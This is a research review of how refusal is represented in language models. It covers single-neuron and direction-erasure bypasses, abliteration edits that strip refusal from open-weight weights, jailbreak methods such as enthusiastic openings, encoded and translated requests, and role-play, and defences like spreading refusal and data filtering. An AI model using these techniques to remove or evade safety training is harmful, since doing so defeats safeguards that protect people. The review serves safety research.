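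The strongest claim that refusal is concentrated is the title of an Apple paper, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026). The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward block, and each model has from hundreds of thousands to more than two million neurons. When the researchers held one neuron at a fixed value while the model read a request and wrote its answer, the models gave coherent answers to an average of 91.7 percent of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the refusal direction in the same models gave 93.1 percent.

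One neuron can be "sufficient to bypass" refusal even if refusal isn't stored in it, because a neuron pushed hard enough can outweigh all the others. Kazemi and colleagues didn't switch the neuron off but forced it to between about 3 and 35 times its usual level on harmful requests, with the sign reversed. In the three-layer example, disabling the first layer leaves a total of 1.5, and the model still refuses. Forcing that layer to contribute −1.0 instead lowers the total to 0.5, and the model stops refusing, even though that layer originally contributed the least.

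Forcing the neuron also damaged the models. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 8.8 points on average, and by 18.2 points for the largest model. A gentler version, which adjusts the push to how active the neuron naturally is on each request, reduced the average loss to 0.6 points and still got answers to 90.4 percent of the harmful requests. This resolves the concern about damage but doesn't show that refusal is stored in the neuron, because the gentler version still pushes the neuron far in the opposite direction on harmful requests.

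Two further findings are evidence against a single store of refusal. In Qwen3-14B, Kazemi and colleagues found three different neurons that each worked alone, which they interpret as a sign of multiple gates. They also had versions of four Qwen3 models without safety training, and in these the chosen neuron already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Safety training therefore probably connected an existing signal to refusal, which would matter for how jailbreak prompts work.

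### Three ways to train a refusal

If refusal is more concentrated than it needs to be, a different kind of training might spread it through the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained each of three base models in three ways. Plain fine-tuning has the model imitate sample answers. Fine-tuning with reasoning adds an explanation of why a request is safe or harmful before each decision. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They then measured how much individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks affected refusal in each of the nine resulting models.

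| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Parts with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 47.8% | 59.6% | One attention head, which works against refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | One feed-forward block |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 21.8% | 34.4% | Many feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 44.2% | 36.0% | Fairly even across parts |
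| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | A few feed-forward blocks, pulling in different directions |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference | 3.4% | 31.6% | Fairly even across parts |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 35.3% | 62.4% | Late feed-forward blocks |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | A feed-forward block that works against refusal |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference | 18.8% | 32.0% | Late feed-forward blocks |

Training changes where refusal comes from, but the same method had different results in different models. Plain fine-tuning made one attention head stand out in Llama but spread the effects fairly evenly in Gemma.

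Spreading refusal out didn't reliably make it stronger. Refusal is spread evenly in both the plain and preference versions of Gemma, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2 percent of the time on one and 3.4 percent on the other. Something other than the number of parts involved must account for most of that gap. Differences in training data may explain some of it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but preference training needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 examples, while the other methods used 20,000 in a different mix.

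The answer also depends on the measurement. In the Llama model that learned with reasoning, the separation between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually through the layers, with no sharp peak, so refusal looks spread out by that measure. But it looks concentrated when measured by the effect on whether the model refused, because one feed-forward block near the end had by far the largest effect.

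Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training must trade off three goals: keeping refusal from depending on a few fragile parts, strengthening it without harming the model's other abilities, and letting developers correct it with small, local edits. None of their three methods achieved all three. The preference-trained version of Gemma spread refusal evenly and resisted jailbreaks well, but it refused almost a third of harmless requests, and adjusting a single attention head made that worse. In all three Llama models, pushing the activations towards refusal destroyed performance on a multiple-choice test, though the models had started only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

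Part of this trade-off follows almost by definition, because changing a single part of the network can't correct refusal if no single part matters much to it. The three-layer example suggests a way out, since refusal there is spread over the layers but an experimenter can still adjust it along one direction. A similar approach worked in Gemma, where pushing the preference version's activations away from refusal across several layers cut refusals of harmless requests from about 31 to 20 percent and only marginally increased successful attacks. But an attacker could use such an edit just as easily.

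The study tested one size of model in each family, and the measurements were somewhat unstable. Between two runs of the same Gemma model, 7 percent of harmless prompts switched from refusal to an answer. The rankings of parts in the plain and preference versions of Gemma were also unreliable, as expected when all the parts have similar effects.

### Spreading refusal on purpose

Huang and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on a few heads for refusal. During extra training on 256 harmful requests, they switched off a random half of the heads at every step, so the model had to learn to refuse with the rest. Afterwards, disabling heads weakened refusal much more gradually. Four strong jailbreak methods, which had produced harmful answers 38 to 100 percent of the time, succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on three of the models and at most 21 percent on the fourth. Refusals of harmless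 requests barely changed. However, they compared these models with the originals, which had no extra training, so some of the improvement could come from the additional refusal examples rather than from switching off heads.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) has a better comparison. The researchers first found the neurons that contributed most to refusal, then kept those switched off while training the model to refuse. They also switched off a random 15 percent of the rest at each step so that the model wouldn't come to depend on a new small group. After training, every neuron worked normally again. The researchers then tested the models against an attacker who can locate and disable safety neurons. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded under the strongest version of that attack.

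| Model | Original | After ordinary extra safety training | After training that spreads refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 18 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 176 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 221 | 142 | 7 |

The middle column shows that more safety training can't explain the whole improvement, at least in the Qwen models. Scores on tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness matched or slightly exceeded the original models' scores. This is good evidence that refusal's dependence on a small set of neurons results from how developers usually train models and is avoidable.

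Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions. Suppose twenty neurons that each contribute 0.1 replaced the three layers. If an attacker disabled any nine, the total would still be 1.1, enough for a refusal. Erasing the direction would bring the total to 0, as before. A defense against one kind of concentration may not protect against another, so developers have to test for each.

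### Which kind of shallow?

Huang and colleagues call reliance on a few heads a form of shallow alignment, borrowing the term Qi and colleagues used for training that mainly changes the first few words of an answer. But a model can have either property without the other. It could use all its heads to produce the words "I cannot" and have no other safeguard once an attacker supplies a different opening. It could also keep refusing at every point in the answer while relying on one small group of heads.

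The experiments support several different senses of the word, and some much better than others:

| Sense of "shallow" | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on few directions | Well supported for harmful requests in open-weight models, though "few" is safer than "one" | Arditi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues, Joad and colleagues |
| Refusal needs only a small share of the network | Partly supported, since the small shares that researchers found leave out parts that also serve other abilities | Wei and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
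| One small part can override the rest | Well supported, but says little about where refusal is stored | Kazemi and colleagues |
| Safety training made its important changes in one place | Weakly supported, since feed-forward weights dominate but no single block does much alone | Zong and colleagues |

Surface-level safety, in the most literal sense, would sit near the network's output. The transplants by Zong and colleagues test this fairly directly. When they copied the last five layers of the safety-trained model in full into the model without safety training, it refused 8 of the 100 harmful requests, no more than it did with the first five or the middle five. Copying the whole second half produced 44 refusals, and copying the first half produced 24. In that model, at least, safety training had made changes that mattered well before the last few layers.

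## Do theories of refusal predict how easily it can be edited out?

Someone who edits a model's weights needs a more definite idea of how refusal works than someone attacking through a chat window. Chat attackers can mix metaphors because their prompts don't depend on getting the mechanism right. Since 2024, people have been removing refusals from open-weight models by directly altering a few groups of weights, without further training. Each version of this technique, called "abliteration", starts from an assumption about where refusal sits in the model.

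| Kind of edit | What it assumes about refusal |
|---|---|
| One direction | A single direction in the activations carries it |
| One direction, cleaned up | A single direction carries it, after subtracting whatever that direction shares with harmless requests |
| Several directions | A handful of directions carry it |
| Module by module | It has no particular shape, but changing the output of individual components can cancel it |

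The first three are "direction-based". In all four, the designer's belief is part of the method, which is a clearer link between theory and attack than anything in the interviews with chat-window attackers. But the link holds only for the designers, because automated programs for this kind of editing and many already-edited models are public, so most users can apply a theory of refusal without having heard of it.

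### A practitioner's claim about newer models

The developer of a module-by-module method says that direction-based edits usually work well on older models but are "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, and that his own method does best on those. If he is right, safety training may have started to spread refusal over more of the network, as holders of the built-in view would hope. But the claim favors his own method, and he made it in unreviewed notes accompanying his code.

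Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited all ten models with three or four direction-based methods and with the developer's alternative. Each edited model then responded to 972 held-out harmful requests, and another model, WildGuard, judged which replies were refusals.

The table shows the change in the edited models' refusal rate from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. If the rate rose from 30 to 45 percent, the entry would be +15. The direction-based column is an average over methods.

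| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After the alternative, the range was 26 points below to 34 points above. The OLMo pair matches the developer's description. Its two releases refused about equally often before editing, and direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one, while the alternative did not. Gemma fits the claim loosely. The larger Qwen pair doesn't fit, because the increase from the older release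 to the newer one was bigger under the alternative than under the direction-based edits it was supposed to replace. Even so, the newer model in that pair refused about as often after either kind of edit, at 40.4 percent of requests after the alternative and an average of 42.1 percent after direction-based edits.

The first column matters because a newer model may refuse more from the start. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor before any edit, but about as often afterwards. The edits therefore removed more refusals from the newer model, so it was less resistant to them than its predecessor.

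### Why the answer keeps changing

Averages hide large differences between methods that share nearly the same assumption. In the larger Qwen pair, one direction-based method left 26.9 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, while another left 4.7 points less. The simplest edit failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3 percent of the requests before the edit and 90.1 percent after it. With the alternative edit, the same model refused only 0.6 percent. Testing only the simplest edit would therefore have made the model seem very robust.

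The choice of requests matters too. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests himself, all about malicious code. On those, direction-based edits left refusal 49.3 points higher in the newer Gemma than in the older one. On the other 772, which came from public test sets, refusal after these edits was 6.8 points lower in the newer model.

Chance also affects the results, because these methods search for a good edit partly at random, and Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the share of refusals changed in all ten cases, typically by about 9 points and once by 25. The 14.2-point increase under the alternative disappeared. Young used this spread to estimate the noise in the larger pairs in two ways. The OLMo increase under direction-based edits was the only change between releases that was distinguishable from noise under both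 estimates.

How hard refusal is to edit out also depends on how hard someone tries. Young gave each method 100 attempts per model and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, as long as it hardly changed how the model began its answers to harmless requests. When he loosened or tightened that limit, the comparison between the two families of edits reversed in three of the four larger pairs, although he checked this only with rough keyword counts. Others have already removed more refusals than Young did with 100 attempts. A public edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 percent, so refusal can be removed even from the newer OLMo model, which resists direction-based edits. On average, these public versions scored within a point of the originals in tests of ability.

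No human checked WildGuard's verdicts on the edited models' replies, which can mix warnings and help in odd ways. The keyword counts that guided the searches differed from WildGuard's by an average of 7 points per model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, but a second judge from a different developer found a similar increase for OLMo, of 32.3 points. The models were tested with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for models that reason before replying.

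### A successful edit doesn't prove the theory behind it

Even if the alternative had beaten the direction-based edits on every new model, that would not show that refusal in those models has no single direction. The alternative makes a much bigger change, altering each group of weights along up to 50 independent patterns, while a direction-based edit uses one to six. It also adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones, which could work whether refusal depends on one direction or fifty. Young accordingly describes his study as a comparison of families of edits and draws no conclusion from it about the geometry of refusal.

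A successful one-direction edit shows that refusal depended on that direction, but other directions may also affect refusal. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions that had nearly the same effect on refusals when added to a model's activations.

A failed edit is just as ambiguous. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output, which partly restores an erased direction. When Young corrected one method for this, the refusals that remained after editing fell by 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B but by only 4.2 on its predecessor. Some of the newer model's apparent resistance to that method therefore came from its architecture rather than its safety training. The correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on tests of ability by an average of 21.4 points, so it damaged more than refusal. In the OLMo pair, the same correction still left a gap of 57 points between the releases, which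 the rescaling can't explain.

Young mentions one possible explanation for the OLMo result, based on an experiment by Andrey Labunets on a much smaller OLMo 2 model. In that experiment, training on more varied refusal openings spread the associated changes in activations over more directions and made one-direction edits less effective. If the same thing happened in the larger models, safety training did make refusal less concentrated, but Young didn't measure this. Later layers might also compensate for a part that an edit has disabled.

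The theory behind an edit is a fairly poor guide to whether the edit will work on a particular model. A red teamer would learn more by trying two kinds of edit than by being right about the geometry of refusal.

### Is there a capable model underneath?

The filter view's second prediction is easier to test: removing the refusals should reveal a willing model with its abilities intact.

On ordinary tasks, it mostly does. Young gave the 42 main edited models from the 2026 study five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. An earlier study by the same researcher, Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, looked more closely at where losses occur. It compared editing tools on 16 models, and for three of them it has scores from before and after editing by three of the tools. Knowledge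 and everyday common sense barely suffered. Arithmetic was less predictable, as these percentages of school mathematics problems solved show:

| Model | Before editing | Tool that searches for an edit | First one-pass tool | Second one-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

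Yi-1.5-9B lost more than a quarter of its original mathematics score with one tool and nothing measurable with the other two. Young suggests that the parts of the network used for mathematics may overlap with those used for refusal. A clumsy edit seems at least as likely, because an unavoidable overlap should have led to damage with all three tools.

However, the main results include refusal rates only for the tool that searches. That tool left Yi-1.5-9B refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. The one-pass tools may have preserved the model's arithmetic ability partly by removing fewer refusals. Young also ran each edit only once, on models with only 7 to 9 billion weights.

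A bigger problem with all these scores is that they measure school mathematics, which nobody trains a model to refuse. Intact arithmetic shows that the edit did little collateral damage, but not that the model can do the forbidden task well. A model can become much more compliant while hardly becoming more capable. In an experiment by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais, which Young cites in the 2026 study, removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

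### What a jailbreak costs

To find out whether a model answers forbidden questions as well as it could, researchers need questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got both by making harmless subjects forbidden. They taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, either with a system prompt or with further training, and then attacked those refusals with eight jailbreak methods. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

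tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model actually answered, so a refusal doesn't show up as a wrong answer.

The tax reached 92 percent on mathematics. The 70-billion-weight Llama originally solved 93.9 percent of the school problems, so a tax that high would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate poorly predicted its tax. Harder problems didn't reliably lead to a higher tax either.

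Two comparisons show that the model still had the ability. When Nikolić and colleagues added an instruction that overrode the system prompt, accuracy returned to its original level. Undoing the refusal training with more training also restored most of the accuracy. The jailbreaks themselves caused the drop in accuracy, because they can distract the model or garble the question.

The filter view is thus right that the capable model remains intact beneath its refusals, but wrong that it is easy to access. An attacker who gets a request past the refusals may still get a worse answer than the model could give. Finding the model intact is rather unsurprising, though, because the researchers added a refusal to a model that was already capable. Real safety training is longer and more varied, and its effects might be more entangled with everything else the model does.

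They partly addressed this objection by testing a model's own refusals. They rewrote school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly declined to solve them. As a control, they rewrote the same problems about unicorns and magic potions. Jailbreaks got the model to answer the dangerous-sounding versions, but its accuracy was up to 26 percent lower than on the control versions. Even here, though, the ability hidden by the refusals was arithmetic, which there is no reason for safety training to alter.

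Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models, up to 405 billion weights, as in smaller ones. In a newer Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable Claude models lost less accuracy. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7 percent. The strongest attack they tested reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2 percent.

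The two studies used different attacks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Llama experiments, the heaviest losses came from methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. The Claude study used fixed templates, most of which disguised the text. More capable models are better at reading disguised text, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the weaker Claude models often failed to read it. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, which makes the losses look smaller.

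Even strong models lost some performance when a task needed a lot of reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0 percent on the set that depended least on it. In a preliminary test on a longer, autonomous task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40 percent on average. Still, the trend favors the filter view's prediction, since better models give jailbroken answers that are closer to their best.

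### When there is less to uncover

All of this assumes that the model learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to prevent that by leaving the material out of the training text. This is usually called data filtering, a confusing name here because developers apply this filter before training, so it isn't there for an attacker to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. They tested the models' dangerous knowledge indirectly, using related questions that aren't very dangerous themselves. On a version of the test where the models couldn't compare the answer options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed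 no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted throughout the 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after the initial training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text alone undid the best of those later safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. This would be expected if the later safeguards suppress knowledge that a model still has, while the filtered models have little of that knowledge.

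O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and anyone who can run a hundred could run more. They think good training data would be scarce, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Their models were also small and weaker than others of their size. The models had no chat training, so the experiment involved no refusals.

Filtering gave only narrow protection, because a filtered model answered questions well when the researchers gave it a relevant passage. The model lacked knowledge but was not inclined to refuse, and a search engine could supply what it lacked. Combining filtering with a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text blocked this attack, but none of the researchers' defenses held when they both supplied the passage and trained the model further.

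Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed. After safety training, those models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, whereas a model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or obliging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pattern and adds that filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone. If the explanation is right, developers can't get a model to refuse just by removing bad examples from its training text.

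Developers may not have to choose between keeping a model ignorant of a subject and teaching it to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Training on unfiltered data could have reached the same poor grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so a model doesn't need to know much about a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

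Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during the initial training. To restore that knowledge in a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

For models trained in these ways, the filter view's second prediction fails, because removing every refusal could leave a model that complies but can provide little information on the subject. This kind of safety is part of the model and hard to reverse, as the built-in view holds, but it has nothing to do with the model's character.

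Outsiders can't easily tell how far this applies to the models people actually attack. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of those that mentioned it gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. If someone edits the refusals out of a downloaded model and gets a useless answer, the edit may have damaged the model, the training text may have had a gap, or the model may never have been good at the task.

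## What do successful jailbreak prompts change inside the model?

A jailbreak prompt can change a model's activations but not its weights. Attackers describe their attacks as slipping past a guard, distracting the model or changing its character. With an open-weight model, researchers can check whether anything in the activations matches these descriptions.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

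In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered the best-known explanation of jailbreaks, although they couldn't look inside the models they attacked. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

Some jailbreak prompts work by exploiting competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation.

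The other is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can learn to read requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse them in that form.

Mismatched generalization predicts that disguises will work, as the filter view does, but it involves no filter. It also exposes a gap in the built-in view, which implies that a network will decline a disguised request if it can read it. Models learn to read such requests and to decline them through different training on different text, so a model can learn one without the other. Competing objectives is closer to the built-in view, because the attacker can leave the request undisguised and change the other demands in the prompt.

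Real filters can have the same gap. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out that a filter less capable than the model it protects will miss disguised prompts that the model can understand. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests of 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all long since replaced by newer models. The replies were labeled by hand. One attack tells the model to open its reply enthusiastically, on the assumption that it will then rarely refuse. This worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, compared with 2 when the opening was neutral. Another attack forbids the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 8 requests, and on none when its rules were reversed. These counts are small, but they suggest that how well an instruction competes with safety training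 depends on its details.

Encoded requests produced the clearest sign of mismatched generalization. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to them than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could read them. It answered 34 percent of the harmful ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them.

This evidence confirms the hypotheses only indirectly, as the paper acknowledges. An attack designed around a theory can succeed for some other reason. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these safety failures as insufficiently understood.

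### Does the model still register the harm?

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations go far enough along the refusal direction. A jailbreak could prevent refusal in at least three ways. It might keep the network from representing the request as harmful. The network might represent the harm, but without this moving its activations along the refusal direction. Or the request might move them in that direction while something else in the prompt moves them back.

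In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models from the Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction much as the refusal direction is computed, using harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, and measured how closely the activations at the end of each prompt aligned with it.

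Successful jailbreaks lowered this signal in most of the models, by a lot in the larger Vicuna and by much less in MPT. But the size of the drop didn't predict whether an attack would succeed. An attack that hides the request among poetry tasks produced one of the largest drops, but it worked on only 33 percent of requests to the larger Vicuna. A role-play attack lowered the signal less in Qwen and worked 97 percent of the time.

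Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give a reason to doubt that this signal was purely about harm. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after a user's message to show where it ends. In Llama and Qwen chat models, Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. At the last token of the request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last marker, requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it was about to answer grouped with the harmless ones.

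Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at a marker where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. When Ball and colleagues instead based the harmfulness direction on all the tokens in the question, the drops in measured harmfulness were smaller in three of the four models. So part of what looked like a failure to recognize harm may have been a weaker tendency to refuse.

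Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they took to mean that the model's judgment hadn't changed.

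The refusal-direction half of this test is weaker than it looks. In an example from the slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding that direction to a question about bomb-making also produced "No". If the direction pushes towards "No" whatever the request, that answer is weak evidence of the model's judgment. A reader of the researchers' forum post about the study raised a related objection, that saying "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction seems to work rather shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because that direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

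Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall in jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some types of attack. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Models can therefore answer a request while their activations still represent it as harmful.

### Different attacks, different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. The separation depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were similar in the middle layers and diverged in the later ones.

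The researchers then compared successful examples of three attacks. The table shows the results for one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and those for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. A plain harmful request activates both signals before the model answers.

| What the attack assumes | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will play a character with no restrictions | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
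| A reworded request will seem acceptable | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| A request disguised as code will pass as programming | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

In Chua and colleagues' results, the model complied with reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present. This doesn't fit their claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked drop along the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts. Suppression may be the usual pattern, but a jailbreak can evidently succeed without it.

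The last column suggests that a model can fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it while writing the answer. The refusal signal also returned during the answers to the role-play and reworded requests, apparently too late to stop them. This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. However, the researchers computed the harm signal in the last column by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful text would probably activate it even if the rest of the network didn't use it.

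Chua and colleagues also trained models to raise both signals together on harmful requests, before and during the answer. On average, attacks then succeeded less than a quarter as often. The training included sample refusals too, which may account for some of the improvement.

Translation provides a more direct look at mismatched generalization. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested 385 harmful requests in 18 languages on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8 percent of them in the languages with the most training data and over 70 percent in those with much less. (Any reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a success for the attacker, so some of these answers may have been useless.)

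In most of the languages where refusals were rare, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the harm signal pointed in a direction that contributed too little to refusal. In some of the languages with the least data, the probe did little better than guessing in the later layers, which suggests that the harm signal itself had largely disappeared. Ifebi and colleagues thus found two internal versions of mismatched generalization. However, a probe can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it, and they trained a separate probe for each language.

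These repetitions used newer models than the 2024 study, but the models were still fairly small. The closest evidence for closed models is the success of Anthropic's activation probe, which suggests that signs of harm usually remained detectable inside Claude Sonnet 4 during recorded attacks.

### One mechanism or many?

Ball and colleagues also found that different types of jailbreak have a common effect on a model's activations. They calculated the average change in activations that each type caused, then subtracted it while models processed successful jailbreaks of the same type and other types. For every type, this lowered the success rate from 100 percent to less than 14 percent on average, and usually to less than 5. Subtracting a random change of the same size left the success rate between 57 and 71 percent. The method even worked on attacks that add strings of nonsense. Adding the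 changes while models processed plain harmful requests made them answer many that they would normally refuse.

Ball and colleagues infer that the changes made by different jailbreaks share a component. That seems right, but the component may not be what makes the jailbreaks work. The models mostly answered the jailbreak versions and refused the plain ones, so each average change includes whatever distinguishes answering from refusing. Subtracting that change would push a model towards refusal regardless of how the attack had worked.

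Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on five open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to predict from a prompt's activations whether it would succeed. When the test included the same kinds of attack as the training data, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

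The probes did much worse on an attack method they hadn't been trained on. Average accuracy was typically below 70 percent and often below chance, with Ministral-8B the main exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of prompts.

The poor transfer may also have another cause. Some methods worked on over 90 percent of requests to Ministral, while the median was 26 percent. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying the method, which wouldn't help with a new one. The results still count against the simplest theory, that every successful jailbreak lowers the same signal by the end of the prompt. If that were true, a probe should have been able to learn the signal from any set of attacks.

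Kirch and colleagues checked whether the probes had found something that affects behavior by using them to alter the model's activations. Pushing activations towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, while pushing them the other way reduced it about as much as additional safety training did. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, so a single direction probably misses part of what makes a jailbreak work.

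The two studies are compatible if attacks work differently at first but tend to produce the same result. A disguise might weaken the harm signal and a role-play might override it, but both would usually make the model less likely to refuse.

### Does role-play change the model's character?

People who write role-play prompts often think they are replacing one character with another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Assistant Axis*. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the model's activations when it acts as its default helpful assistant. This direction closely matched the main way the roles' activations differed.

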